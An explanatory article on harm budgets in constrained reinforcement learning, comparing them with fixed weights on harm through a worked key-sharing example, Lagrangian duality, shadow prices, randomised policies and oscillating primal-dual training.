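# Harm budgets in constrained reinforcement learning as an alternative to a fixed weight on harm

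## Two ways to make an agent take account of harm

Constrained reinforcement learning trains software agents to earn as much reward as possible while keeping one or more measured quantities within limits that a designer chooses. When the quantity is harm to people or to other agents, the limit is a harm budget. In a simpler method, the designer multiplies the harm by a fixed weight, subtracts the product from the reward and trains the agent to maximise the result. Both methods address the problem that an agent rewarded only for its task has no reason to avoid harming others, and no designer can list in advance everything that it might damage.

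### What the agent maximises

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state (where a robot stands and what it carries, for instance). It takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. Training makes behaviour that worked more likely and behaviour that failed less likely, as OpenAI explained when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing how safely agents learn.

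The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one full run of the task. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The environment and the policy can both involve chance, so the same policy may produce different returns on different runs. The algorithm therefore searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the ways an episode could go. A value function V gives the expected return from each state onwards.

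Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a door. Its best policy is to take the shortest route, even if that runs through somebody's flower bed, because the reward doesn't include damage to the flowers.

### The caring coefficient

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put the flowers' owner into the reward. In their basic setting one agent learns and acts, and when it has finished, others use the same environment. The learning agent may not know who these others are or what they want. It therefore works with a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V), and receives the reward

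- α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) at every step before the last, and
- α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′) at the step that ends its task.

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and r₁ the agent's own task reward. The sum is the return that others can expect in the state the agent leaves behind. The designer fixes the caring coefficients, α₁ and α₂, before training. The agent considers only its task reward when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and ignores that reward when α₁ = 0. Only the ratio of α₁ to α₂ affects which policy is best, so it is convenient to hold α₁ at 1 and use α₂ as the weight on the sum.

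The garden reappears in their experiments as a small grid that three agents want to cross. The garden's owner, called Alice in a later version of the example, loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. The learning agent tramples the flowers when it gives her welfare a coefficient of 0 and walks around them when the coefficient is 1. At 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which protects the garden from everyone but forces the third agent, Bob, to take the longer path. A large weight on one party's welfare can thus leave another worse off.

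The formula also rewards the agent for making others better off than they were. To penalize harm without rewarding benefits, Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state in which the agent began. The agent then loses reward if others end up worse off than at the start, but gains nothing if they end up better off. In one of their grid environments, six agents take turns playing with a doll, and each would like to find it close to its own door. The learning agent leaves the doll near the majority under the original formula, but under the variant it puts the doll back where it was, because leaving it anywhere else would hurt one of the six. Alamdari and colleagues note that the best policy under the variant may still do harm and then just enough good to cancel it.

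### The one key in Craft World

Their most useful experiment for comparing a weight with a budget has two agents acting at the same time. At every step, the learning agent receives α₁ times its own reward plus α₂ times the other agent's reward. The setting is Craft World, a grid modelled loosely on the game Minecraft. Both agents enter at the same corner, and each has to fetch wood and a hammer, build a box in a factory and leave. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. An agent loses one point for each step it takes, and 100 points if it never gets to build its box. The other agent follows a fixed routine. It takes the key if it is there, and otherwise gathers its materials and waits for the key to be returned.

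Alamdari and colleagues found that the trained agent behaved in one of three ways, depending on α₂. It left with the key, it used the key first and took one extra step to return it on the way out, or it waited for the other agent to use the key first.

| Behaviour of the learning agent | Its own return | The other agent's return | Harm cost | Best when α₂ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the key | −24 | −123 | 98 | below 1/90 |
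| Returns the key | −25 | −33 | 8 | between 1/90 and 1 |
| Waits for the key | −33 | −25 | 0 | above 1 |

The limits in the last column follow from simple algebra. With α₁ = 1, keeping the key is worth −24 − 123α₂ to the learning agent, returning it −25 − 33α₂ and waiting −33 − 25α₂. Returning beats keeping when

−25 − 33α₂ > −24 − 123α₂, that is, 90α₂ > 1, so α₂ > 1/90.

Waiting beats returning when

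−33 − 25α₂ > −25 − 33α₂, that is, 8α₂ > 8, so α₂ > 1.

Both thresholds make intuitive sense. The learning agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so very little concern for the other agent is enough to make it return the key. By waiting, it loses eight points and saves the other agent eight, so it waits only if it counts the other's points for more than its own. The combined return is −58 whether or not it waits, and the only difference is who goes first.

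The harm cost column is not part of the original experiment, but it can be calculated from the returns. The baseline is −25, the other agent's best return under any of the three behaviours, and every point below it counts as one unit of harm. Keeping the key then causes 98 units of harm, returning it causes 8 and waiting causes none. Measuring from this baseline does not change the thresholds, since it adds the same constant to the score of all three behaviours. α₂ is now the weight on each unit of harm.

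### Why the right weight is hard to find

As the last column shows, the weights are a poor guide to what the agent will do. A designer who sets α₂ to 0.01, thinking of it as a small but real concern for others, gets an agent that leaves with the key. At 0.02 the harm falls from 98 to 8, and nothing changes from there up to 0.99. The lower threshold also depends on the 100-point penalty for failing to build a box, a number someone had to make up. Had the penalty been 1,000, the threshold would have been 1/990.

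Alamdari and colleagues list the difficulty of choosing coefficients as a limitation. Different agents may gain reward on very different scales, and although the coefficients could in principle correct for that, "in general it may be difficult to determine appropriate values for them". The conference version, *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), still includes this sentence. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), the same group recommended the method as a way for an AI system to respect people with different values, with a separate coefficient for each person or group. They suggest giving larger coefficients to those who are worse off, but leave the designer to decide how large.

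A designer can choose the weight by trying many values and comparing the results. In the 2021 experiments, the agent was trained 700 times, with α₂ rising from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01, in a version of Craft World where the agents take turns and the learning agent can also haul extra materials for its successor. The combined return was highest at an intermediate value of α₂. At higher values, the 2022 version reports, the agent made large sacrifices for small benefits to its successor, and the average return of the two fell. The sweep took a little over two and a half hours on one machine, which is practical for a toy grid, but few people would want to run 700 trials of a delivery robot on a real street to find a weight that makes it stop for pedestrians.

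Other fixed-weight methods have the same difficulty. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had an agent estimate another's welfare by imagining swapping places with it, then average that estimate with its own value according to a "selfishness" parameter. They tested it on a robot sharing a room with a cat, where each could injure the other. Less selfish robots hurt the cat less often, but they also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps, because the cat was the only danger to the robot and left the room once injured. For comparison, they trained a robot with a plain penalty of 100 points for hurting the cat, a number they also had to choose by hand.

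### Fixing the harm and letting the weight follow

The alternative is to keep harm out of the reward and record it separately. In Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, the environment returns two numbers at each step: a task reward r and a cost c. In their experiments c is 1 if the robot does something unsafe at that step, such as driving into an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. The training problem is then to

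maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over episodes and each sum runs over the steps of one episode. If c counts collisions, d is the number of collisions per episode that the designer will accept on average. If c measures harm to others, d is the harm budget. A sequential decision problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process. It can have several costs, each with its own limit.

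Limits on expected cost are much older than Safety Gym. Ross and Varadarajan's 1989 paper *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* already describes a limit on average expected cost as the more commonly studied kind of constraint, and contrasts it with a stricter one. Feinberg and Shwartz studied the version with discounted rewards and several limits at once in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996). Eitan Altman brought the theory together in 1999, with applications such as maximizing the traffic through a network while keeping delays low. Ray and colleagues adopt his formulation and call it the de facto standard for their field.

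In Craft World, a budget of 98 allows the learning agent to keep the key, which it does because that saves a step. With a budget of 8, its best policy is to return the key, and with a budget of 0, it has to wait. For budgets in between, the agent can do slightly better by choosing at random between two behaviours, because the limit applies only to the average. The designer can get any of these results without knowing the weights 1/90 and 1.

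The word "budget" also appears in the 2021 paper, with another meaning. In one variant of their formula, Alamdari and colleagues describe α₂ as a budget for how much reward the agent will give up so that others can carry out their tasks. A harm budget instead limits how much others lose, and the agent may have to give up a great deal to stay within it.

OpenAI illustrates the difference between the two methods with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy even after the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training process raises the fine until the car meets that rate, so the designer doesn't have to choose the trade-off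 between earnings and collisions.

Fixing the collision rate still involves a fine, but training works it out (as the multiplier, in the language of optimisation) instead of the designer supplying it. A designer who fixes the fine knows in advance how much task reward the car should give up to avoid one more collision, but finds out only after training how many collisions there will be. If the designer fixes the collision rate instead, they know how many collisions to expect, provided that training succeeds, and learn afterwards how many trips were lost for each collision avoided.

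Ray and colleagues think the second position is better for safety, for two reasons. First, nobody can tell which penalty will produce a desired level of safety without running the training. Too small a penalty leaves the agent dangerous, and too large a one may stop it from learning anything. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't keep the agent safe while it is still learning. The Craft World results support the first reason, because the threshold of 1/90 is easy to see from the returns, but those returns came from training.

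Ray and colleagues also report an objection that their two reasons do not answer. Someone still has to write the cost function, and d is, in their words, "a human-selected hyperparameter", a setting that a person picks before training starts. Critics therefore say that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Ray and colleagues reply that a cost function could be learned from human data, as reward functions already are, and that a rule such as not striking people should carry over between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular widget. This may help with the cost function, but it does not supply a value for d.

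In Craft World, a designer who wants a budget has to decide that the other agent is entitled to −25, and then choose between a limit of 8 and a limit of 0. Both limits give the same combined return and differ only in which agent has to wait for the key. A designer using a caring coefficient faces the same choice when deciding whether to set α₂ above or below 1. So the budget may have removed a value judgement from the design, or it may have changed the judgement from how heavily to weight harm to how much harm to allow.

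## How a budget determines the weight on harm

Training algorithms use a standard technique from constrained optimisation. They replace the limit on harm with a penalty, then search for the weight on that penalty that enforces the budget.

### From a limit to a penalty

Write J_R(π) for the expected task reward of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected harm cost, which may not exceed d. The Lagrangian puts both quantities into one formula:

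L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The bracket is positive when the policy exceeds the budget and negative when it is under budget. The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of excess. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes it as "a learned penalty coefficient". For any one value of λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is equivalent to maximising J_R − λJ_C, which is what an agent with a fixed weight of λ on harm does.

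To get the limit back, imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget even slightly, the opponent can raise λ for ever and push L down to minus infinity. If the policy stays within the budget, raising λ can only increase L or leave it unchanged, so the opponent picks λ = 0 and L equals the task reward. The constrained problem is therefore the same as

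max over π of (min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)).

This is hard to solve directly, but it becomes easier if the opponent has to choose first and the agent replies:

min over λ ≥ 0 of (max over π of L(π, λ)).

The inner maximum depends only on λ and is called the dual function, g(λ). Computing it for one value of λ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc at each step. The outer problem is a search for one number, or one per limit if there are several. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) points out that g is always convex, because L is a straight line in λ for each policy and g is the height of the highest line at each λ. A downhill search therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

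Swapping the order of the maximization over policies and the minimization over λ can change the answer. For any policy within the budget, L is at least as large as J_R, so g(λ) is never below the best reward that the budget allows. The difference between the lowest value of g and that best reward is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, minimizing g over λ gives the true value of the constrained problem.

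### Craft World with a budget of 20

The key in Craft World makes a convenient test. The learning agent can keep it (task reward −24, harm 98), return it (−25 and 8) or wait for the other agent to use it first (−33 and 0). Treat these as the only behaviours available, and set d = 20. The Lagrangian is then

- −24 − 78λ for keeping the key,
- −25 + 12λ for returning it,
- −33 + 20λ for waiting.

At λ = 0, keeping the key scores highest. As λ increases, that score falls and the score for returning the key rises, until the two are equal at λ = 1/90, where −24 − 78λ = −25 + 12λ. Returning the key then scores highest up to λ = 1, and waiting scores highest beyond that. The scores for returning and waiting both rise with λ, so g is lowest at λ = 1/90, where its value is −25 + 12/90, or about −24.87.

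None of the three behaviours has an expected task reward of −24.87, but a mixture of two of them does. If the agent keeps the key with probability p and otherwise returns it, its expected harm is 8 + 90p, which equals 20 when p = 12/90. Its expected task reward is then −25 + 12/90, or about −24.87. This equals the lowest value of g, so the duality gap is zero.

This agent always uses the key first. It then leaves with the key in two runs out of 15 and puts it back on its way out in the other 13. Only one of its decisions involves chance. This fits a general result that Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) takes from Altman's book: a solvable problem with n limits always has a best policy that randomises in n states or fewer.

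With this budget, the size of the penalty for failing to build a box determines how often the agent takes the key, whereas with a fixed weight it can determine whether the agent takes the key at all. If the penalty were 1,000 points instead of 100, the agent would leave with the key in about 1.2% of runs instead of 13%, but expected harm would be 20 in both cases.

### Why the gap closes

Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). Their theorem covers discounted returns, whereas Craft World adds up rewards and costs without discounting, but the calculation above directly confirms that the gap is zero there too.

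The zero duality gap is not obvious, because zero gaps are typical of convex problems and this problem is not convex in the policy. An agent's early actions change which states it reaches later, so averaging the action probabilities of two policies doesn't average their returns.

The proof gets round this by describing each policy by its occupation measure ρ(s, a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Expected return is then a weighted sum,

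J_R = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a),

and expected cost has the same form. Moreover, if two policies have occupation measures ρ₁ and ρ₂, any weighted average of ρ₁ and ρ₂ is the occupation measure of some third policy. Szepesvári gives the recipe for the case of finitely many states and actions: in state s, choose action a with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

A half-and-half mixture of the best policy for a budget of d₁ and the best policy for a budget of d₂ causes harm of at most the average of the two budgets and earns the average of the two rewards. The best reward for the average budget is therefore at least the average of the best rewards. This means the return-cost frontier is concave, so it never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Together with Slater's condition, concavity makes the duality gap zero.

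The argument depends on randomised policies. Even when both original policies are deterministic, the policy that mixes them usually has to randomise somewhere. Without randomisation, the frontier breaks up into separate points and steps, and the proof fails.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, the same change of variables turns the whole problem into a linear program, a result that Szepesvári credits to Altman. Paternain and colleagues work with continuous states and actions and extend the theorem to policies represented by neural networks. If the network can approximate every possible policy to within an error ε, the gap is at most

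(B₀ + λB) · ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ bounds the task reward per step, B bounds the cost and λ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. The guarantee is therefore weaker for budgets that are expensive to meet.

They also concede that most networks in use are less flexible than this, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. Such a policy can't choose randomly between steering left and steering right of an obstacle, because the average of the two actions steers straight into it.

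In their experiment, an agent has to cross a river by one of two bridges. The shorter route uses the unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the best policy for each multiplier exactly, the gap almost vanished. When they replaced that exact computation with a single approximate learning step, the gap shrank more slowly. When they merged squares of the grid so that the policy could not tell them apart, the gap widened, and with the coarsest grid the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

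### The multiplier as a price

A zero gap has a useful consequence for the multiplier. Let π\* be the best policy within the budget and λ\* the value that minimises g. Then

J_R(π\*) = g(λ\*) ≥ L(π\*, λ\*) = J_R(π\*) − λ\*(J_C(π\*) − d) ≥ J_R(π\*).

The first inequality holds because g is a maximum over all policies, and the last because π\* stays within the budget. Since the chain begins and ends with the same number, every term in it must be equal, and so

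λ\*(J_C(π\*) − d) = 0.

This condition is called complementary slackness. Either the multiplier is zero or the agent causes exactly the harm that the budget allows.

A similar argument gives the multiplier its meaning as a price. Write P(d) for the best expected reward with budget d, which is the height of the return-cost frontier at d. For any other budget d′,

P(d′) ≤ P(d) + λ\*(d′ − d).

The frontier therefore lies on or below a straight line of slope λ\* that touches it at d. Where the frontier is smooth, this line is its tangent, and λ\* is the reward gained per unit of extra budget, called the shadow price. At a corner, more than one such line touches the frontier, so λ\* can take a range of values.

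Craft World has a frontier with corners at 0, 8 and 98, and its solution for every budget is as follows.

| Harm budget d | Multiplier λ | Best policy | Expected task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 98 | 0 | Keeps the key | −24 |
| Exactly 98 | Any value from 0 to 1/90 | Keeps the key | −24 |
| Between 8 and 98 | 1/90 | Keeps the key with probability (d − 8)/90, otherwise returns it | −25 + (d − 8)/90 |
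| Exactly 8 | Any value from 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key | −25 |
| Between 0 and 8 | 1 | Returns the key with probability d/8, otherwise waits | −33 + d |
| Exactly 0 | Any value from 1 upwards | Waits | −33 |

The values 1/90 and 1 are also the weights at which the agent trained by Alamdari and colleagues switched behaviour. They must match because an optimal policy can mix two behaviours only if they score equally, which happens only at the weight where the agent would switch.

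The table also shows that the multiplier is a poor measure of the amount of harm. Budgets of 9 and 97 produce very different agents, but both have a multiplier of 1/90. Budgets of 7 and 9 produce similar amounts of harm, but the multiplier is 90 times larger at 7. The multiplier is better understood as the rate at which the agent gives up task reward to reduce harm a little further. If it were the value that the agent places on other people's welfare, that value would rise ninetyfold when the budget falls from 9 to 7.

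The reward lost by tightening a budget has to be measured in each task. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues measured it in eight simulated robot tasks, four about navigation and four about speed, in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained agents with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 and plotted the return and cost of each. The slope of the resulting frontier differed between tasks and between cost limits in the same task, so tightening the limit by one unit could reduce reward a lot in one region and hardly at all in another. They conclude that researchers should look at the frontier when choosing cost limits, and they recommend a set of limits for each task.

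This advice is sensible, but following it requires the trial and error with weights that a budget was meant to avoid. The whole study took 2,480 training runs.

### Agents that may not toss coins

An engineer may not want an agent that decides at random whether to harm someone. Szepesvári illustrates the general objection to random decisions with a website's users, for whom "a dice decides what they see", which raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability. Random decisions in self-driving cars raise the same questions. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the decisions reproducible, he says, but no easier to explain or to answer for.

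If the Craft World agent has to behave the same way every time, its best option with a budget of 20 is to return the key, for a reward of −25. The dual function doesn't change, because for any fixed λ, randomising between two behaviours never scores higher than the better of the two. Its minimum is still −24.87, so there is a duality gap of 0.13. Returning the key leaves a slack of 12, and the gap is exactly the multiplier, 1/90, times this slack.

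The gap can be larger. With a budget of 7, returning the key every time is no longer allowed, so a deterministic agent has to wait and earns −33. An agent that can randomise returns the key in seven runs out of eight and waits in the other, earning −26 on average. The deterministic agent therefore earns seven points less, but the other agent suffers no harm instead of an average of seven units. Szepesvári notes that, in general, the loss from ruling out randomisation can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy.

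Deterministic policies are also harder to compute. Szepesvári presents a proof, based on Eugene Feinberg's work, that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a given set of limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The proof constructs limits that a deterministic policy can meet only by visiting every point of a network exactly once before returning to the start, and finding such a tour is a well-known hard problem. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives an algorithm that finds near-optimal deterministic policies under limits on expected cost, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A designer who objects to choosing actions at random can therefore still use a budget, though the simple search over λ no longer suffices.

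### Why the correct weight is not enough

Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that a budget is just an indirect way of choosing a weight, so that one could find λ\*, fix it, and train an ordinary agent with that weight on harm.

With a budget of 20 in Craft World, the correct weight is 1/90. At that weight, keeping the key scores −24 − 98/90 and returning it scores −25 − 8/90. Both come to about −25.09, as does every mixture of the two. This reward doesn't favor any of these policies, so an agent trained with it may end up always keeping the key, which causes almost five times the permitted harm. A slightly smaller weight makes the agent always keep the key, and a slightly larger one makes it always return the key, so no fixed weight singles out the policy that causes 20 units of harm.

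*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. An agent moves between three places. From the middle it can go to either side, and from a side it can stay or go back to the middle. It must spend at least a third of its time on each side and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle. If it chooses between its two options at random at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place, which solves the problem.

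If we replace the two requirements with weights and set both below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the sides. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays on that side forever. The correct weights are 1 and 1, but they make every place worth the same, so every possible policy is optimal and the weights don't determine what the agent should do.

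In 2019 the same four researchers wrote that the constrained and weighted problems are equivalent, and in 2021 they wrote that the two are not. The statements are compatible because the first was about values and the second about policies. With the correct weight, the weighted problem gives the right value for the best reward achievable within the budget, and the best budgeted policy is always among those that maximise the weighted reward. But other policies may also maximise it, and some of these may break the budget. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common because a problem with a single reward always has a deterministic best policy, so whenever the budgeted problem needs a randomised one, the weighted problem must have at least two solutions.

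Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she plays. But if she therefore plays rock every time, Bob can switch to paper and win. Only an even mixture is safe for her if Bob changes his strategy.

In Craft World, the opponent who chooses λ plays the part of Bob. If the agent always keeps the key, the opponent can lower the agent's score without limit by raising λ. If the agent always returns the key, the opponent can set λ to zero, which leaves the agent with −25. With the 12/90 mixture, expected harm is exactly 20, so the bracket in the Lagrangian is zero and the score is −24.87 for every λ. An algorithm therefore has to find a policy that is best for λ\* and also gives the opponent no reason to move away from λ\*.

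Szepesvári argues that limits on expected cost make the reward hypothesis look too narrow. The hypothesis is Richard Sutton's claim that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proved more broadly that no reward that stays the same over time and depends only on the current state and action can express every problem in a class that includes constrained ones. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) set out to specify exactly which requirements goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

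How much this matters in practice depends on the task. In Craft World, weights can produce all three corner policies, with harms of 98, 8 and 0, and fail only for budgets in between. It is unclear whether anyone would want an average harm of 20. For a designer who is content with one of the corners, the only drawback of using a weight is having to find it. In the three-place problem, the only acceptable policy is a mixture, so no weight works.

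### Why the agent spends its allowance

By complementary slackness, a positive multiplier means that the agent causes exactly as much harm as the budget allows. In Craft World with a budget of 20, the agent leaves with the key in two runs out of 15 to save itself one step, and each time the other agent loses 90 points as a result. Returning the key every time would reduce harm to 8 units and lower task reward by 0.13 points on average. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.02 on harm would never leave with the key to save one step.

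The reason is that the objective gives no credit for staying below the limit. Spoor and colleagues, following Ray and colleagues, describe this as a saturation effect: once a system meets its safety threshold, further improvements don't make it any safer. That is reasonable for the torque on a robot's joint, which does no damage below a certain level. It is much less reasonable for harm to others, since 20 units of harm are worse than 8 even if the designer has decided to tolerate 20. (Adding a small fixed weight to the budget would restore the missing incentive.)

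The two-bridge experiment creates the same incentive. The limit allows the agent to use the unsafe bridge in one episode out of a hundred, and because that route is shorter, the highest-scoring policy within the limit would use it that often.

When a harm budget applies to an average, less harm in one situation also allows more in another, so the best action in one state can depend on how often the agent starts in a different one. Szepesvári gives an example with two states, in which only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right has no decision to make and adds one point to a second score, which must average at least zero. An agent that starts on the left can stay there, which changes neither score, or move right, which earns one point of task reward but takes one point off the second score. If the agent starts on the left in half of all episodes, its best policy is to move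 right every time it starts there. If it starts there in 80% of episodes, it should move right only one time in four, and if it always starts there, it should never move.

The same thing happens to the agent waiting for the key. Suppose that agent is present in only half of all episodes, and in the others the learning agent can keep the key without harming anyone. Because the budget of 20 is an average over all episodes, it now permits an average of 40 units of harm in the episodes where the other agent is present. The learning agent can therefore keep the key in 32 out of 90 of those episodes, or about 36%, compared with 13% before. The multiplier is still 1/90. The other agent suffers more harm, on average, in each episode where it is present, only because it is present less often. This would not happen with a fixed weight, because the learning agent would then weigh the 90 points against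 the one step separately in each episode.

### Budgets that no policy can meet

Any weight on harm gives the agent something to maximise, however badly the designer chose it. A budget may ask for the impossible. Suppose the designer of Craft World measures harm from a baseline of −20, which the other agent never reaches even if it gets the key first. Keeping the key then counts as 103 units of harm, returning it as 13 and waiting as 5. With a budget of 3, the Lagrangian is

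- −24 − 100λ for keeping the key,
- −25 − 10λ for returning it,
- −33 − 2λ for waiting.

Every line slopes downwards, so g has no lowest point and λ keeps growing throughout training. Paternain and colleagues describe the multiplier in such cases as having infinite norm. Once λ passes 1, the agent waits, which is the least harmful thing it can do. Further increases only shrink the task's relative importance towards zero. In Craft World the agent still builds its box eventually, but for a delivery robot the least harmful policy might be to stay in the depot.

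The original Craft World budget is 0. Waiting meets it exactly, but no policy stays below it, so Slater's condition fails and the theorem does not guarantee a zero duality gap. The gap is still zero in this case, but any multiplier of 1 or more works.

With a single limit, a designer can check in advance whether a budget is possible by training an agent only to minimise harm, then comparing the resulting harm with d. The check depends on how well the training works, because a particular neural network may fail to meet a budget that some policy could meet. If the multiplier keeps growing, the designer can't tell from that alone whether the budget is impossible or the network is unable to meet it.

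## Learning the multiplier and why it oscillates

Finding λ\* by minimising the dual function requires the best policy for every λ tried, and with a neural network each of those policies takes a full training run. To avoid this, training algorithms adjust the policy and the multiplier together in small steps, but the two often oscillate around the solution instead of converging to it.

### The primal-dual loop

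A primal-dual method for a harm budget repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the task reward r and the harm cost c at every step.
2. Average the total harm per episode to estimate J_C.
3. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.

The last step adjusts λ to reduce the Lagrangian, whose slope in λ is −(J_C − d). When harm exceeds the budget, λ rises and the next policy update puts more weight on harm. When harm is under budget, λ falls. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for harm.

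Stooke and colleagues also train separate networks to predict future reward and future harm, because a single prediction of r − λc goes out of date whenever λ changes. They divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ, since a large λ would otherwise change the policy too much in one update and destabilise learning.

### A multiplier that moves slowly

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that such a loop converges if the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy. Write η_λ(k) and η_θ(k) for the step sizes of the multiplier and the policy in round k. The proof requires

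Σ η_λ(k) = Σ η_θ(k) = ∞, Σ (η_λ(k)² + η_θ(k)²) < ∞, and η_λ(k)/η_θ(k) → 0.

The steps add up to infinity, so λ can reach its target however far away it starts. Random errors in the estimates average out because the squares of the steps have a finite sum. The last condition gives the policy time to adapt almost fully to each value of λ before λ changes much. Steps of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy satisfy all three conditions.

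The theorem guarantees only a local solution. To show that this solution stays within the budget, Tessler and colleagues have to assume that an agent trained only to reduce harm can never get stuck with harm above the budget.

Tessler and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque below 25%. A fixed weight of 0.1 on torque was too high for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, which used 13.9% torque and earned almost nothing. The same weight was too low for a humanoid, which used 28.5%. With a learned multiplier, the runner earned about 1,547 points at 26.7% torque and the humanoid about 606 at 24.3%. Three of the six robots still finished slightly above the limit, the runner by the most. To avoid oscillations, they updated the multiplier with a step size of 0.0000005, which shrank further during training.

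Stooke and colleagues point out that when the multiplier moves this slowly, the policy may exceed the budget for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

### Craft World, round by round

Craft World with a budget of 20 is small enough to work through by hand. We assume that λ starts at 0, the step size η is 0.0002, and the agent finds the exact best policy for the current λ in every round. The agent keeps the key when λ is below 1/90, or about 0.0111, and returns it when λ is above that. Keeping the key causes 98 units of harm, which is 78 over budget, so λ rises by 0.0002 × 78 = 0.0156. Returning it causes 8 units, which is 12 under budget, so λ falls by 0.0002 × 12 = 0.0024.

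| Round | λ at the start of the round | What the agent does | Harm | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Keeps the key | 98 | +0.0156 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.0156, then 0.0132 | Returns it | 8 | −0.0024 each |
| 4 | 0.0108 | Keeps the key | 98 | +0.0156 |
| 5 to 11 | From 0.0264 down to 0.0120 | Returns it | 8 | −0.0024 each |
| 12 | 0.0096 | Keeps the key | 98 | +0.0156 |
| 13 to 18 | From 0.0252 down to 0.0132 | Returns it | 8 | −0.0024 each |
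| 19 | 0.0108 | Keeps the key | 98 | +0.0156 |

In round 19, λ returns to its value from round 4, so the same 15 rounds repeat forever. The agent keeps the key in two of them. Average harm over the cycle is (2 × 98 + 13 × 8)/15 = 20, exactly the budget, although no single round has a harm of 20. Average task reward is −24.87, the best that the budget allows.

The average comes out right for a simple reason. Step 4 sets λ to at least λ + η(J_C − d), so a multiplier that starts at zero is always at least η times the sum of all excesses so far. After K rounds, therefore,

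average harm − d ≤ λ/(ηK).

In the trace, λ never rises above 0.0264, so after 1,000 rounds the average can exceed the budget by no more than 0.13. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) analyses the same average for several agents under several limits, with a step size proportional to 1/√K. If the multipliers stay bounded, the bound on the average excess also shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The analysis allows each policy update to fall short of the best response by a bounded amount, as updates to a neural network will.

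A smaller step size brings λ closer to the right value, but the agent's behavior still oscillates. With η = 0.00002, the agent keeps the key for the first eight rounds. After that, λ stays between about 0.0109 and 0.0127, but harm still jumps between 8 and 98.

This matters when training stops. An engineer who halts the loop at an arbitrary moment has a 13/15 chance of getting an agent that always returns the key and a 2/15 chance of getting one that always keeps it. Harm averages 20 over the possible stopping times, but the engineer deploys only one agent, and the one that keeps the key causes 98 units of harm in every episode.

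### Convergence on average and convergence at the end

In the theory of games between two learners, a method has average-iterate convergence if the average of its policies and multipliers over training approaches the solution, and last-iterate convergence if the latest policy and multiplier do. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) point out that the standard guarantees for gradient-based constrained reinforcement learning cover only average-iterate convergence.

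In one experiment, a simulated robot had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. In a single training run, the robot alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. The learning curve averaged over several runs looked smooth because different runs were at different points in this cycle.

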